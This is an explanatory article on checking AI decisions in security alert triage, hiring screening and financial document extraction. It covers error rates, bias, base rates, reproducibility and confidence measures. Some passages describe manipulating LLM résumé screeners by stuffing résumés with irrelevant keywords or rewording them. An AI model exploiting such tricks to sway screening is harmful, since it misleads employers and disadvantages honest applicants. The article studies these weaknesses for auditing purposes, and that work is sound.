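# Verifying AI decisions in security and business: errors, bias and new vulnerabilities

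## What has to be checked when an AI system makes decisions at work?

Organisations use AI systems to make decisions that employees once made case by case, such as whether a security alert needs attention, whether a figure in a document is right, or whether a job applicant gets an interview. A decision here means an AI output that someone acts on. Verifying these decisions means finding out how often they are wrong, whether they disadvantage some groups more than others, and whether an outsider can manipulate them.

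### A closed alert and a rejected applicant

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. Its monitoring tools raise alerts about events such as unusual sign-ins, and its analysts triage them by closing each alert or investigating it further. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that does part of this triage at Sophos, a company that runs such a centre for many client organisations. When an alert arrives, the system looks up how analysts treated similar alerts over the past day, week and month, both at that client and across all clients. It combines this history with facts about the alert, such as the number of accounts and machines involved. A statistical model then estimates the probability that an analyst would investigate the alert. If the estimate falls below a threshold,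 the system closes the alert before any analyst sees it. Over six months the system handled about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. If a closed alert came from a real intrusion, the defenders would miss a sign of the attack and the attacker could continue.

In newer systems, AI agents carry out the investigation. These agents are programs that use language models to run searches and draw a conclusion from the results. Elastic, a software company, describes a set-up in which fixed queries close the obvious false alarms, agents investigate the rest, and a final agent writes a verdict before an analyst opens the case. Elastic reports that AI closes 12% of its cases without an analyst.

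In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4 million job applications that went through pymetrics, a company that sold screening models to employers. Employers sent applicants to the pymetrics platform to play 12 or 16 online games, which measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model by comparing the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role with random profiles from its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 produced "do not recommend", the result for 41.8% of applications on average. A position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for recruiters to read, so Bommasani and colleagues treat this result as a rejection, although they could not observe what each employer did next. Pymetrics kept the game results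 for 330 days and reused them if the applicant applied to another of its clients.

Courts are now considering whether the vendor or the employer makes such a decision. Derek Mobley alleges that companies using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 positions, according to the trade publication HR Dive. In May 2025 a US federal court let his age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants, and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) quotes the court on the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" them. Workday answered in November 2026 that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It also disputes that its AI scored the applicants and says that each customer switches on and configures the features, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring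 Class Action* (2026). If customers configure the tools differently, a vendor's test of its model does not cover every version used on applicants.

### Error, bias and vulnerability

An error is a wrong decision, such as closing an alert about a real attack or rejecting an applicant who would have done the job well. Bias means that decisions affect groups unequally, and it can exist even when no single decision can be shown to be wrong. A vulnerability is a weakness in the system or its output that someone can exploit. A system can pass a test for one of these and fail a test for another.

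A bias test alone cannot distinguish a fair résumé screener from one that fails to separate suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tested eight free chatbot services, some in two versions. He wrote three fictitious résumés, varied only the name and email address to suggest different races and genders, and asked each chatbot for a rating from 1 to 100. He then submitted nameless copies of the same résumés for jobs they did not fit. Grok 3 showed no detectable demographic bias, but its scores were even across groups because it rated nearly everyone highly. For the same human-resources job, it gave a human-resources manager and a call-centre team manager 92 each, and a finance manager 89. GPT-4o, which separated matched from mismatched résumés best, gave the three candidates 83, 61 and 24. Yet it rated the weakest résumé 3 to 5 points lower, on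 average, with a name than without one. That penalty fell on all six combinations of race and gender, so it looks more like a reaction to names in general than to any one group. Newer models have since replaced these, and the results are little guide to current hiring software, but bias tests still have the same limitation.

Webster also tested for exploitable weaknesses. He submitted a service-industry résumé for a finance director's job and stuffed it with financial terms that made no sense in context, such as a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital. The terms strongly affected some chatbots' ratings. A test that used only honest résumés would not have found this weakness.

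*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers reworded the résumés of 102 synthetic candidates in 17 occupations without changing the job-relevant facts. Even the language models that ranked candidates best reversed a large share of their decisions when the wording changed. Such a reversal is an error if the wording is accidental, but a vulnerability if an applicant has worked out which wording succeeds.

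Turcotte and colleagues consider the risk of manipulation low for the alert system at Sophos. They reason that an attacker would have to imitate harmless activity so consistently that analysts themselves labelled it benign, and would more likely try to avoid setting off the detectors. This judgement about what attackers would find worthwhile is weaker evidence than a trial in which someone tries to fool the system.

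### One decision and a system that makes thousands

A person checks one decision by reopening the case and judging from the evidence whether the answer was right. Sophos supports this by showing analysts each alert's score with the features that contributed most to it. Checking the system requires measuring rates, such as the error rate, over many decisions. Both checks are needed because a reviewer cannot tell from an error rate which alerts were wrongly closed, or from one wrongly closed alert how many others there are.

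Some faults appear only across many decisions, so a reviewer who looks at one decision at a time cannot notice them. In the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. That gap passes the usual American test, which uses the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected at the highest rate. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.62% failed the test for Black applicants. They also found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions received "do not recommend" from all ten, more than chance would produce.

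Checks can take place before or after a system goes into use. Beforehand, developers can run it on old cases with known outcomes. Turcotte and colleagues did this with past alerts, always testing on alerts newer than those used for training. They found a threshold at which the model would remove 34% of alerts while wrongly closing 1.5% of those that deserved investigation. Tests on old cases cannot establish how well the system copes once attackers or client networks change. The live system therefore sends people a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have closed, spread evenly across alert categories. Turcotte and colleagues used this sampling to estimate a false-negative rate of 1.36% in use. Sampling catches only the errors in the sample, and the rest have already taken effect.

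### The basic measures

Ground truth is the correct answer against which a decision is scored. A false positive is a harmless case that the system flags, and a false negative is a real problem that it misses or dismisses. In hiring, the system looks for suitable applicants, so rejecting a good candidate is a false negative, like missing an attack in security. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. Recall is the share of real cases that the system flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that contain what the system is looking for.

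*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) defines the two error rates as conditional probabilities. The false-negative rate is the probability that the system raises no alarm, given an intrusion; the false-positive rate is the probability that it raises one, given no intrusion. Neither depends on how common intrusions are, but precision does:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

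Suppose that 10 of 10,000 alerts are real attacks and that the system is right on 99% of each kind. The expected numbers are:

| | Flagged | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless alerts | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109.8 | 9,890.2 | 10,000 |

The system flags about 110 alerts, of which about 10 are real, so its precision is about 9% even though it is right 99% of the time. Stefan Axelsson described this problem, the base-rate fallacy, for intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) returns to his argument and finds that the field still has no clear idea of how low a "low" false alarm rate must be. In this example, the false-positive rate would have to drop from 1% to about 0.1% for half of the flagged alerts to be real.

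Actual base rates can be lower still. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from a supercomputing centre in Illinois and could link only about 0.01% of them to successful attacks. At that base rate, the same system would have a precision of about 1%. Test sets often contain a much higher share of attacks. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built one in which 225 of 1,247 alerts were attack-related, and the system's precision there would be about 96%. A precision figure is therefore of little use without the base rate.

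Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, misleads in a different way. A system that closes all 10,000 alerts misses every attack, but it is right 9,990 times. Its accuracy is 99.9%, higher than that of the system in the table, and 99.9% of its closures are correct. Tsegai and colleagues warn against judging a system by the workload it saves for the same reason, since closing every alert cuts the analysts' workload to zero. Of these measures, only recall shows the failure, because it falls to zero when every attack is missed.

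The two kinds of error are rarely equally harmful. In alert triage, a missed threat lets an intrusion continue undetected, whereas a harmless alert that stays open only waits for an analyst. *REFINE* (2026), a method for automating this triage, therefore seeks the highest accuracy only among procedures with a recall of 1.0. The errors are harder to rank in hiring, because a bad hire harms the employer and a wrong rejection harms the applicant.

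### Late and missing ground truth

All these measures assume that someone knows the right answer, but in security it often comes late. At the centre that Yang and colleagues studied, staff detected 66% of successful attacks on the same day, but the investigation took 53 days on average. *CORTEX* (2025), another study of automated triage, cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. An error rate calculated at the end of the month can therefore count some closures as correct that later prove wrong.

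Many alerts are never reopened once they are closed, so nobody learns whether the decision was right. At Sophos, an alert that analysts leave out of an investigation is labelled "benign" at once, so the ground truth for that alert is the analyst's decision. A model that repeats an analyst's mistake then scores as correct. Customers report many of these mistakes, and Sophos corrects the labels, but not always in time. Turcotte and colleagues' system missed two security incidents entirely, and they traced both to alerts that analysts had mislabelled.

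People also have to agree on which alerts count as true positives, because changing the definition changes every measure above. Yang and colleagues classed at least 27% of their alerts as failed attacks, which could be counted either way, and 49% as "benign triggers", where the rule fired correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated program that the organisation had chosen to keep. Four of the 11 successful attacks in the period were not detectable from the network alerts, so a triage model could have had perfect recall on those alerts and still missed more than a third of the successful attacks.

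In hiring, an employer sees how well people work only if it hires them, so it never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) calls this the selective labels problem. It also affects interview results. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) had demographic data on every applicant to the firm it studied, but outcomes only for those the firm had interviewed. Sophos can have an analyst check a sample of the cases its system would close with a few minutes' work, but to check a hiring model's rejections, an employer would have to hire people the model had turned down.

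Scoring the model only on the people who were accepted does not solve the problem, because past selection can distort the sample in either direction. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* describes a hypothetical manager who feels threatened by competent women and hires only women who interviewed below average. His records will make women look like weaker workers than they are. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) gives the example of a manager who sets a higher bar for Black applicants than for white ones. The few who clear it are unusually strong, so a model trained on their performance predicts higher productivity for Black applicants, and the more biased the manager was, the higher the prediction. The employment records alone do not show which of these histories produced them.

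Differences in selection rates can be measured despite this difficulty. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that they depend only on who was accepted, which the employer knows for every applicant, whereas comparing error rates between groups requires the outcomes of rejected applicants. Bommasani and colleagues could therefore measure racial gaps at hundreds of positions where enough applicants had reported their race. But they had no independent measure of applicant quality, so they could not establish whether the models picked people who were good at the job.

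## How is accuracy tested before an AI system is put to work?

Document work is easier to test than alert triage or hiring, because the correct answer is often on the page. A tester collects documents, records the correct answer for each item, runs the system and counts the matches. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, used this method to compare the standard a company sees in a demonstration of a tool with the standard Ahuja thinks a regulated firm needs before it relies on that tool every day.

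### Passing a demonstration and passing for production

Ahuja, an independent researcher, chose six tasks from financial services:

| Task | What the model had to do | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Field extraction | Find 12 defined items in a fund's offering document | 1.000 |
| Name screening | Compare the parties in a subscription document with a list of 36 entries | 0.983 |
| Reconciliation | Check whether a closing balance follows from an opening balance and 15 to 24 transactions, and give any discrepancy | 0.799 |
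| Client categorisation | Classify a client under MiFID II, the EU's investment-services law, and state the criterion | 0.889 |
| Summary | Summarise a filing in under 400 words and cite a source for every material claim | 0.964 |
| Comparison | Compare fees and liquidity terms across four filings | 0.881 |

The first four tasks used documents that Ahuja generated, and the last two used real public filings. For the filings, a script checked only whether the cited passages or figures appeared in the source, so a score of 0.964 does not mean the summaries were complete or sensible.

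Ahuja gave each task to four language models: a frontier closed model, a mid-tier closed model and two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model worked in three set-ups. In the first, it only performed the task. In the second, it also had to cite a passage for each answer, state its confidence, and decline to answer where the document gave no answer. In the third, it then reread its output against the source and corrected it. The six tasks, four models and three set-ups made 72 configurations. Ahuja ran each configuration three times and scored a total of 5,093 elements, which are single items such as an extracted field.

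A configuration passed the "demonstration bar" if it got every element right in one run on one case, and 57 of the 72 did. The "production bar" has four criteria:

- Accuracy: at least 99% of elements are correct across every case and every repeat.
- Reproducibility: the same input gives the same output each time.
- Groundedness: at least 95% of cited passages occur in the source document.
- Detectability: stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with an area under the curve of at least 0.70.

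The area under the curve measures how well a system's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calculates it by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and finding the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Eight right answers and two wrong ones make 16 pairs. If the right answer has the higher confidence in 12 of them, the area is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

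Only 32 configurations passed the production bar. Of the 25 that passed the demonstration and then failed, 22 fell short on accuracy, 15 on confidence, 8 on reproducibility and 6 on citations. Three failed on reproducibility alone and two on accuracy alone. Ahuja concludes that accuracy alone does not predict whether a tool is ready. That holds for the three that failed only on reproducibility, but a firm would have caught the other 22 by measuring accuracy over all the cases and repeats, so most of the gap between the demonstration and production results comes from judging a tool on one case.

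The number 32 also depends on the thresholds Ahuja chose. They reflect one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm requires, and Ahuja publishes them so that others can dispute them. Rabanser and colleagues similarly propose that an organisation could require AI agents to meet minimum levels of consistency and safety before they move from a pilot into production, much as aviation systems need certification before they enter service.

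### Extracting a figure and working one out

Every model in Ahuja's study extracted all 12 fields correctly in every set-up, and Ahuja calls this task solved. The result applies to short lists of fields in clean documents. In *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for turning PDFs into structured data, the frontier models produced no valid output for a financial reporting template with 369 fields.

Handwriting is another obstacle. In *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe a system that drafts digital records from registers in Bangladesh. They trained a small open model on about 130,000 labelled pages and tested it on villages that were not in the training data. The model scored 95% on index pages and 97% on full records. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest commercial model they tried, scored 79% and 81% even with worked examples.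 A firm therefore cannot assume that a general model's accuracy on typed documents will carry over to its own archive.

Reconciliation had the lowest accuracy of the six tasks in Ahuja's study, mostly because one of the open-weight models scored 0.319. The other three models scored between 0.917 and 0.986. The low-scoring model still averaged 0.927 across all six tasks, so its failure on reconciliation can't be seen from its average alone.

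Ahuja traced the low score to the two parts of the question, which were whether the accounts balanced and, if not, by how much they were off. Half of the cases contained a planted discrepancy. The model was right about whether the accounts balanced roughly half the time, as it would be by guessing, and it gave the correct amount far less often. In a demonstration that asks only whether there is a discrepancy, a guess has an even chance of being right, and the tool then seems to have spotted the problem. An accountant who needs the amount to correct the books would get a wrong figure most of the time.

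*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of accounting, found a related split, in which some models recorded plausible transactions but then failed to total them. Tumpati and colleagues generated bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents for fictional businesses. Six models had to turn each bundle into journal entries, which record single transactions, and then into a balance sheet. The best model, GPT-5, got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. Tumpati and colleagues also added up each model's journal entries themselves. DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the correct balance sheet in 47% of cases, but the balance sheet it reported was correct in only 7%. Three other models had gaps of 26 to 31 percentage points.

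In another 230 bundles, the documents contradicted one another, and the right response was to report the contradiction and its type. The six models detected a problem in 1,110 of 1,380 attempts and identified the right type in 994. Accuracy also depends on how hard the test cases are. Gemini 3 Flash's balance sheets were right about nine times in ten on the simplest bundles and almost never on the most complex.

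### Asking the same question again

A firm that has to justify a decision to an auditor needs to know whether the system would give the same answer again. Testers usually check this by setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, to zero and repeating the request. Ahuja did this three times for each configuration and found that 99% of the items were the same in all runs for field extraction, but only 53% were for the comparison of four filings.

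*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) tested repeatability on newer models and real documents. The task was to judge whether public files on blood glucose meters met US Food and Drug Administration requirements, with "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" and "Cannot determine" as the possible answers. Suzuki used seven commercial models, each through two online services, and sent each combination the same 70 requests five times a day on two consecutive days. Twelve of the 14 combinations changed their answer to at least one request. The least stable combination changed its answer to 18 of the 70 requests within one day.

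When given the same requests repeatedly within a day, Claude Opus 5.5, accessed through Anthropic's own service, changed its answer to 11 of them but cited different passages for 23. One of these requests asked whether a study had used at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level. In one run, the model cited a study with ten meters and answered "Satisfied". In another, it cited a different study in the same document, with two measurements per meter, and answered "Not satisfied". In the other three runs that day, it answered "Cannot determine". A reviewer who saw only one of these answers, with its quotation, could not have known from it that the others were possible.

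Setting the temperature to zero no longer solves the problem. Eight of the 14 combinations rejected the setting, and Google's four accept but ignore it. Even at zero, output can vary because a server handles several people's requests together, and the grouping slightly alters the arithmetic. Suzuki demonstrated this with an open-weight model on a private server. When the software kept the arithmetic independent of the grouping, all 350 outputs matched those from requests sent one at a time. Without that safeguard, the output varied for 58 of the 70 requests, and the answer itself varied for five. The safeguard made the run 18% slower.

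In an earlier study, *LLM Output Drift*, IBM employees Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran five models on financial tasks, some based on real bank filings. Two small models gave identical output every time, while the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in 12.5% of runs. They concluded that small models suit regulated work better. But Suzuki made a single model stable or unstable by changing only how the server ran it, so model size may not be the most important factor.

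Repeating a test a few times reveals little about how consistently the system handles any one document. Suzuki points out that after five identical answers, the chance of a different answer on each run could still be as high as 45%. By the same calculation, after three identical answers, the number in Ahuja's study, it could be as high as 63%. Pooling many documents gives a better estimate of how often the system varies overall, but it does not identify which documents are affected.

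Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task and scored consistency with a simple formula, in which p is the share of runs that succeed:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

A model scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four. Rabanser and colleagues found that even recent models were only modestly consistent, and that overall reliability improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases. Because a model that always fails also scores 1, a repeatability test cannot replace an accuracy test. Suzuki makes the same point about stable answers, and did not measure whether any of the assessments were right.

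### Citations and stated confidence

Ahuja's citation test needs no judgement because it only checks whether a quoted passage occurs in the document. On the real filings, 93% of the cited passages in the summaries and 92% of those in the comparisons passed. The first attempt gave worse results because the script searched a converted copy of each filing. When Ahuja searched the originals, 20% of the apparent failures turned out to be conversion errors.

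A cited passage can be real and still not support the answer. Tumpati and colleagues found that when Gemini 3 Flash had the right account and amount in a journal entry, it cited the wrong documents 52% of the time. Telling the model more firmly to cite its evidence lowered that rate by only 1.4 percentage points. Ahuja's test would not detect this kind of error if the quoted words were genuine.

The models' stated confidence was also weak evidence that a claim was right. The average area under the curve was 0.63 in the set-up with citations and confidence and 0.65 with the self-check, both below Ahuja's threshold of 0.70. For summaries of real filings it was 0.52, so claims stated with high confidence were hardly more likely to be right than those stated with low confidence.

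In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) got a similar result on real business invoices. GPT-4o's stated confidence reached 0.69, and asking it five times and measuring how often its answers matched reached 0.74. Kumar then trained a separate program to predict errors from 40 signals, including how legible the scan was and whether a second, differently worded request produced the same value. This program reached 0.93. Kumar works for a software company, Perfios, and the test covered only 267 fields, but the large gap suggests that the condition of the page helps predict errors that the model's own estimate misses.

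A confidence score can also be calculated from the probability that a language model assigns to each token it writes. A token is a short piece of text, such as a digit or part of a word. Munim and colleagues used the lowest probability within each field as that field's confidence score, which gave an area between 0.92 and 0.97 on the land records. Kumar averaged these probabilities for GPT-4o and got only 0.71. Averaging does not explain the difference, because it worked nearly as well as the minimum on the Bengali index pages. Munim and colleagues had trained their model on thousands of similar pages, which may have made its probabilities more informative, but the two studies differ in too many respects to be sure. Either way, a firm has to test a confidence score on its own documents before using it to decide what to check.

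### How much a person still has to check

If a system's confidence helps predict which answers are wrong, a reviewer can start with the least confident answers and stop at some threshold. Ahuja defines the "review burden" as the share of output that the reviewer must inspect, and allowed at most 1% of elements to remain wrong after review. To imitate real use, Ahuja chose the threshold using half of the cases and applied it to the other half.

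| Set-up | Output to review | Error limit held | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 configurations | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Citations, confidence and self-check | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Every answer from the plain set-up needs review because the set-up gives reviewers nothing to sort by. It answered 96.2% of questions correctly, against 94.8% for each of the other two. Asking for citations and confidence therefore saved reviewing time without making the tool more accurate.

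The self-checking set-up broke the error limit in four configurations out of 20, and the set-up without the self-check did so in three, a difference that could easily be chance. These counts do not support the sharp contrast in Ahuja's abstract, which describes the self-checking set-up as the only one that "fails to hold the error tolerance". The self-check raised the share of genuine citations from 93% to 95%, but Ahuja found no detectable gain in accuracy over the plain set-up. Accuracy rose in four cases and fell in 11, which could also be chance. Ahuja considers the sample of six tasks and four models too small for firm comparisons between set-ups.

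Choosing the threshold after seeing which answers are wrong can make the review burden look smaller. With that hindsight, Ahuja's figure falls from 100% to 38% for the plain set-up and from 49% to 40% for citations and confidence. For the self-check it rises from 44% to 47%, although the hindsight figure should be the minimum. This may be because the threshold chosen in advance let reviewers skip too many answers, as the four broken limits suggest.

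Munim and colleagues had similar trouble applying a threshold to new material. The lowest threshold that gave 99% accuracy in one group of villages gave 98.7% in another. In practice they use a stricter threshold, which sends 53% of index pages to a quick check. Of those pages, 99.3% were entirely correct, but the figure was below 99% in five of the 15 test villages. They recommend starting each new village with a stricter threshold and an audit.

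The share of output that needs review also doesn't show how long the review takes. In the land-records project, a person looks at every page, so the review burden in Ahuja's sense is 100%. Yet the four operators timed by Munim and colleagues worked about three times faster when correcting drafts than when typing from the scans. On the index pages, they got every field right on 59 of 60 checked drafts and 56 of 60 typed pages. Ahuja likewise argues that full review can be worthwhile in extraction, where checking an answer is much quicker than producing it, but not in work where checking means making the whole judgement again.

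### Where the answer key comes from

All of these figures depend on the answer key. For the first four tasks, Ahuja's script chose the values, wrote a document around them and saved the same values as the key. Nobody had to read the documents to create the key, so it contains no errors from misreading. But such documents are cleaner than real ones, with no scanning faults, broken tables or inconsistent drafting, so Ahuja treats the accuracy figures as upper bounds. Designers can make generated documents harder, as *ExtractBench Pro* (2026) does by imitating difficult real examples, but they have to know which difficulties to include.

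For real documents, people usually write the answer key, and they make mistakes. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) describes a test of 2,967 questions on 495 annual reports. Two people independently answered a sample of 46 questions and settled their disagreements by returning to the reports. Spörer then had several models answer all the questions and re-examined every case in which an automated grader marked a model wrong. This review led to 67 corrections of incomplete answers in the key and 15 corrections of answers containing claims that the report did not support.

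The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 88.4% on this test, and people working without time pressure scored 82.8% on an earlier version. The comparison favours the model because its score leaves out cases in which the search step failed to find the relevant passage, while the human score covers the whole task. Claude Opus 4.6 also graded most of the models, including itself.

Rechecking only the questions where the model and the answer key disagree is efficient, but it misses any mistakes they share. A second benchmark, *ExtractBench* (2026), may be more likely to have shared mistakes because its designers used groups of frontier models to help write the answer keys for real documents.

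Errors in a test's answer key do the most harm to the scores of good systems. In *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, Zhang (2026) corrected 106 of the 1,082 entries in a varied set of questions about long documents, including financial reports. One entry gave the change in Amazon's return allowance as 60.3%, but the allowance had fallen from 156 to 62, so the correct answer was −60.3%. A strong system loses a mark for answering such a question correctly, while a weak one would probably have got it wrong anyway. Zhang found the errors mainly by checking confident answers from one system that had been marked wrong, so the share of errors in the whole answer key is still unknown.

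Generating the documents did not fully protect Ahuja from errors either. In one categorisation case, the client's figures fell below every threshold for a professional client, but the answer key recorded them as meeting the thresholds. Two models lost marks for answering correctly, and a third appeared perfect because it gave the same wrong answer as the key. Ahuja's several layers of automated checks, including a second program that recalculated every statistic, all missed the error because they tested the arithmetic and assumed the key was correct. Ahuja found it only after noticing an implausible result. The figures in the document were as intended, but the key applied the law to them incorrectly. Ahuja now derives the keys a second time from the finished documents wherever a calculation can settle the answer, but no such check exists for keys that rest on legal judgement.

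Errors in a test's answer key also distort measurements of whether an agent's confidence matches its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, because an earlier audit had found errors in them. On the remaining tasks, the agents' stated confidence matched their results noticeably better. In the faulty tasks, agents that were confident in a right answer had counted as overconfident because the key marked the answer wrong.

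## Can AI checks catch an AI system's mistakes?

Tests like Ahuja's compare a system's output with a known answer. Once the system is in use, the correct answers aren't known, so organisations add automated checks, which test decisions without involving a person. A check may be a fixed rule, a trial run of the AI's output, or a review by the same model or a separate one.

### What each kind of check can detect

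A fixed rule tests a condition that someone wrote in advance. It takes little computing power and gives the same result every time, but it misses any kind of error its author did not foresee. For instance, Ahuja's script could confirm that a quotation appeared in a document, but not that the quotation supported the answer.

Running the result means executing what the AI produced and observing what happens. A program that gives the wrong output on test data fails, whatever the model wrote about it. This check covers only the cases someone runs, and it works only on output that can be executed. A verdict that an alert is harmless can't be, so automated checks on alert triage rely heavily on models reviewing evidence.

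A model that reviews its own work may notice a contradiction or a skipped step, but it starts from the reasoning that led to the mistake. Ahuja's self-checking pass on business documents did not detectably improve accuracy. A separate model, or a fresh session of the same one, can judge the evidence without seeing that reasoning, but it still cannot consider evidence that nobody collected.

### Triage with the evidence supplied

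*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on SIABench, a set of security-analysis tasks that includes 135 alerts. Each alert came with a file of recorded network traffic, about 10,000 packets long, from which a detection program had generated the alert, so the model had the relevant evidence from the start. The model could run analysis tools on the file and had to decide whether the alert was a true or false positive.

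The first dataset had 50 real attacks and 50 false alarms. The second had 5 real attacks and 30 false alarms.

| Model | Attacks recognised, first dataset | False alarms recognised, first dataset | Accuracy, first dataset | Accuracy, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 98% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 96% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 89% | 86% |
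| GPT-4o-mini | 43 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 75% | 51% |

The second dataset contains only five attacks, so it provides little evidence about how often the models miss them. Each of the four models recognised four of the five, which is consistent with a true recall anywhere between about 28% and 99%. The models differ in accuracy only because they classified the false alarms differently. GPT-4o-mini mistook 16 of these for attacks.

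Half of the alerts in the first dataset were real. If only one in a thousand were, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made errors at the same rates, about 1% of the alerts it flagged as real would be real.

The models did worse on longer investigations. Jajodia and colleagues also gave them 25 incidents with a total of 229 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions per incident, but it got every question right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. An early failure often caused later ones. For example, a model that could not extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic could not answer questions about what the PDF did.

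### Triage when the agent has to search

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, their set of 1,247 alerts, to test whether agents can find the evidence themselves. They replayed four days of recorded activity on an organisation's network through the kind of log-search system analysts use. Given only one alert, an agent had to choose what to search for, on which machine and over what period, and then either escalate the alert to an analyst or dismiss it.

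They compared five common ways of organising an agent's work, all using GPT-4.1:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and answers in one pass.
- ReAct makes up to five searches and chooses each one after reading the last result.
- Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority decision.
- Self-Refine investigates, then reviews and revises its own decision.
- Chain-of-Verification writes questions that would test its decision, answers them and then revises.

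All five methods missed at least 40.4% of the 225 attack alerts. Direct-Prompt, the simplest, missed the fewest. Self-Consistency missed 54.2% and Chain-of-Verification missed 70.2%, although they used five to seven times as many tokens as Direct-Prompt.

The contrast with SIABench is not a controlled comparison, because GPT-4.1 is older than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the two sets contain different kinds of alert. The agents' search records are better evidence of what went wrong.

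### Why the agents dismissed real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues analysed the transcripts of all 6,235 investigations and found three recurring problems.

The agents often treated an empty search result as a reason to close an alert, although it shows only that no record matched the search terms within the chosen time window. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of attacks after finding nothing.

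This problem is hard to see in the overall totals, because investigations that found nothing led to 937 correct dismissals as well as 211 missed attacks. Harder alerts may also leave fewer records to find, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that empty searches caused the misses. But Direct-Prompt and ReAct both retrieved records on 120 of the attack alerts, and of these Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. The two performed about equally well when they had evidence, but ReAct found none much more often.

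Two self-review methods, Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, introduced more errors than they corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 errors and making 79 right answers wrong. In 74 of the 95 cases, it had retrieved no new record and only reinterpreted what it already had. Its false positives rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 decisions and made 132 right ones wrong, but it mostly erred in the other direction, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67. Self-review therefore did not consistently err by being too strict or too lenient.

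Four of the approaches made fewer successful searches before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though dismissal is the riskier decision. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Direct-Prompt retrieved about the same amount in both cases.

Most of the missed attacks could be recognised. Of the 225 attacks, 199 were escalated by at least one of the five approaches, and 26 were missed by all five. But the approaches also raised different false alarms, and 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts were escalated by at least one of them.

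### A proposal, a challenge and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, a system that addresses these three problems by dividing the investigation among three language-model agents and an ordinary program. It works in rounds:

1. An agent called the Strategist decides what evidence it needs and requests up to five searches. The program runs them and adds the results to a shared record that the agents can extend but not overwrite. The record distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed to run.
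2. The Strategist proposes a decision and cites the entries that support it. If it has used up its searches, it must make a proposal from what it has.
3. The Adversary receives the proposal and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It checks whether the evidence supports the claims. It can then object that some evidence contradicts the proposal, or that specific missing evidence could change it.
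4. The Judge weighs the proposal and the objection against the evidence. It needs concrete signs of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs evidence of a harmless explanation or a search complete enough to justify closing the case. If important evidence is missing, it orders another round and lists what to look for. It must decide by the third round.

In one case, a user's account logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes from the same internal address. The Strategist called this an attack, with a confidence of 0.95, because logins so close together looked automated. The Adversary objected that the record contained no failed logins and none from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert as harmless.

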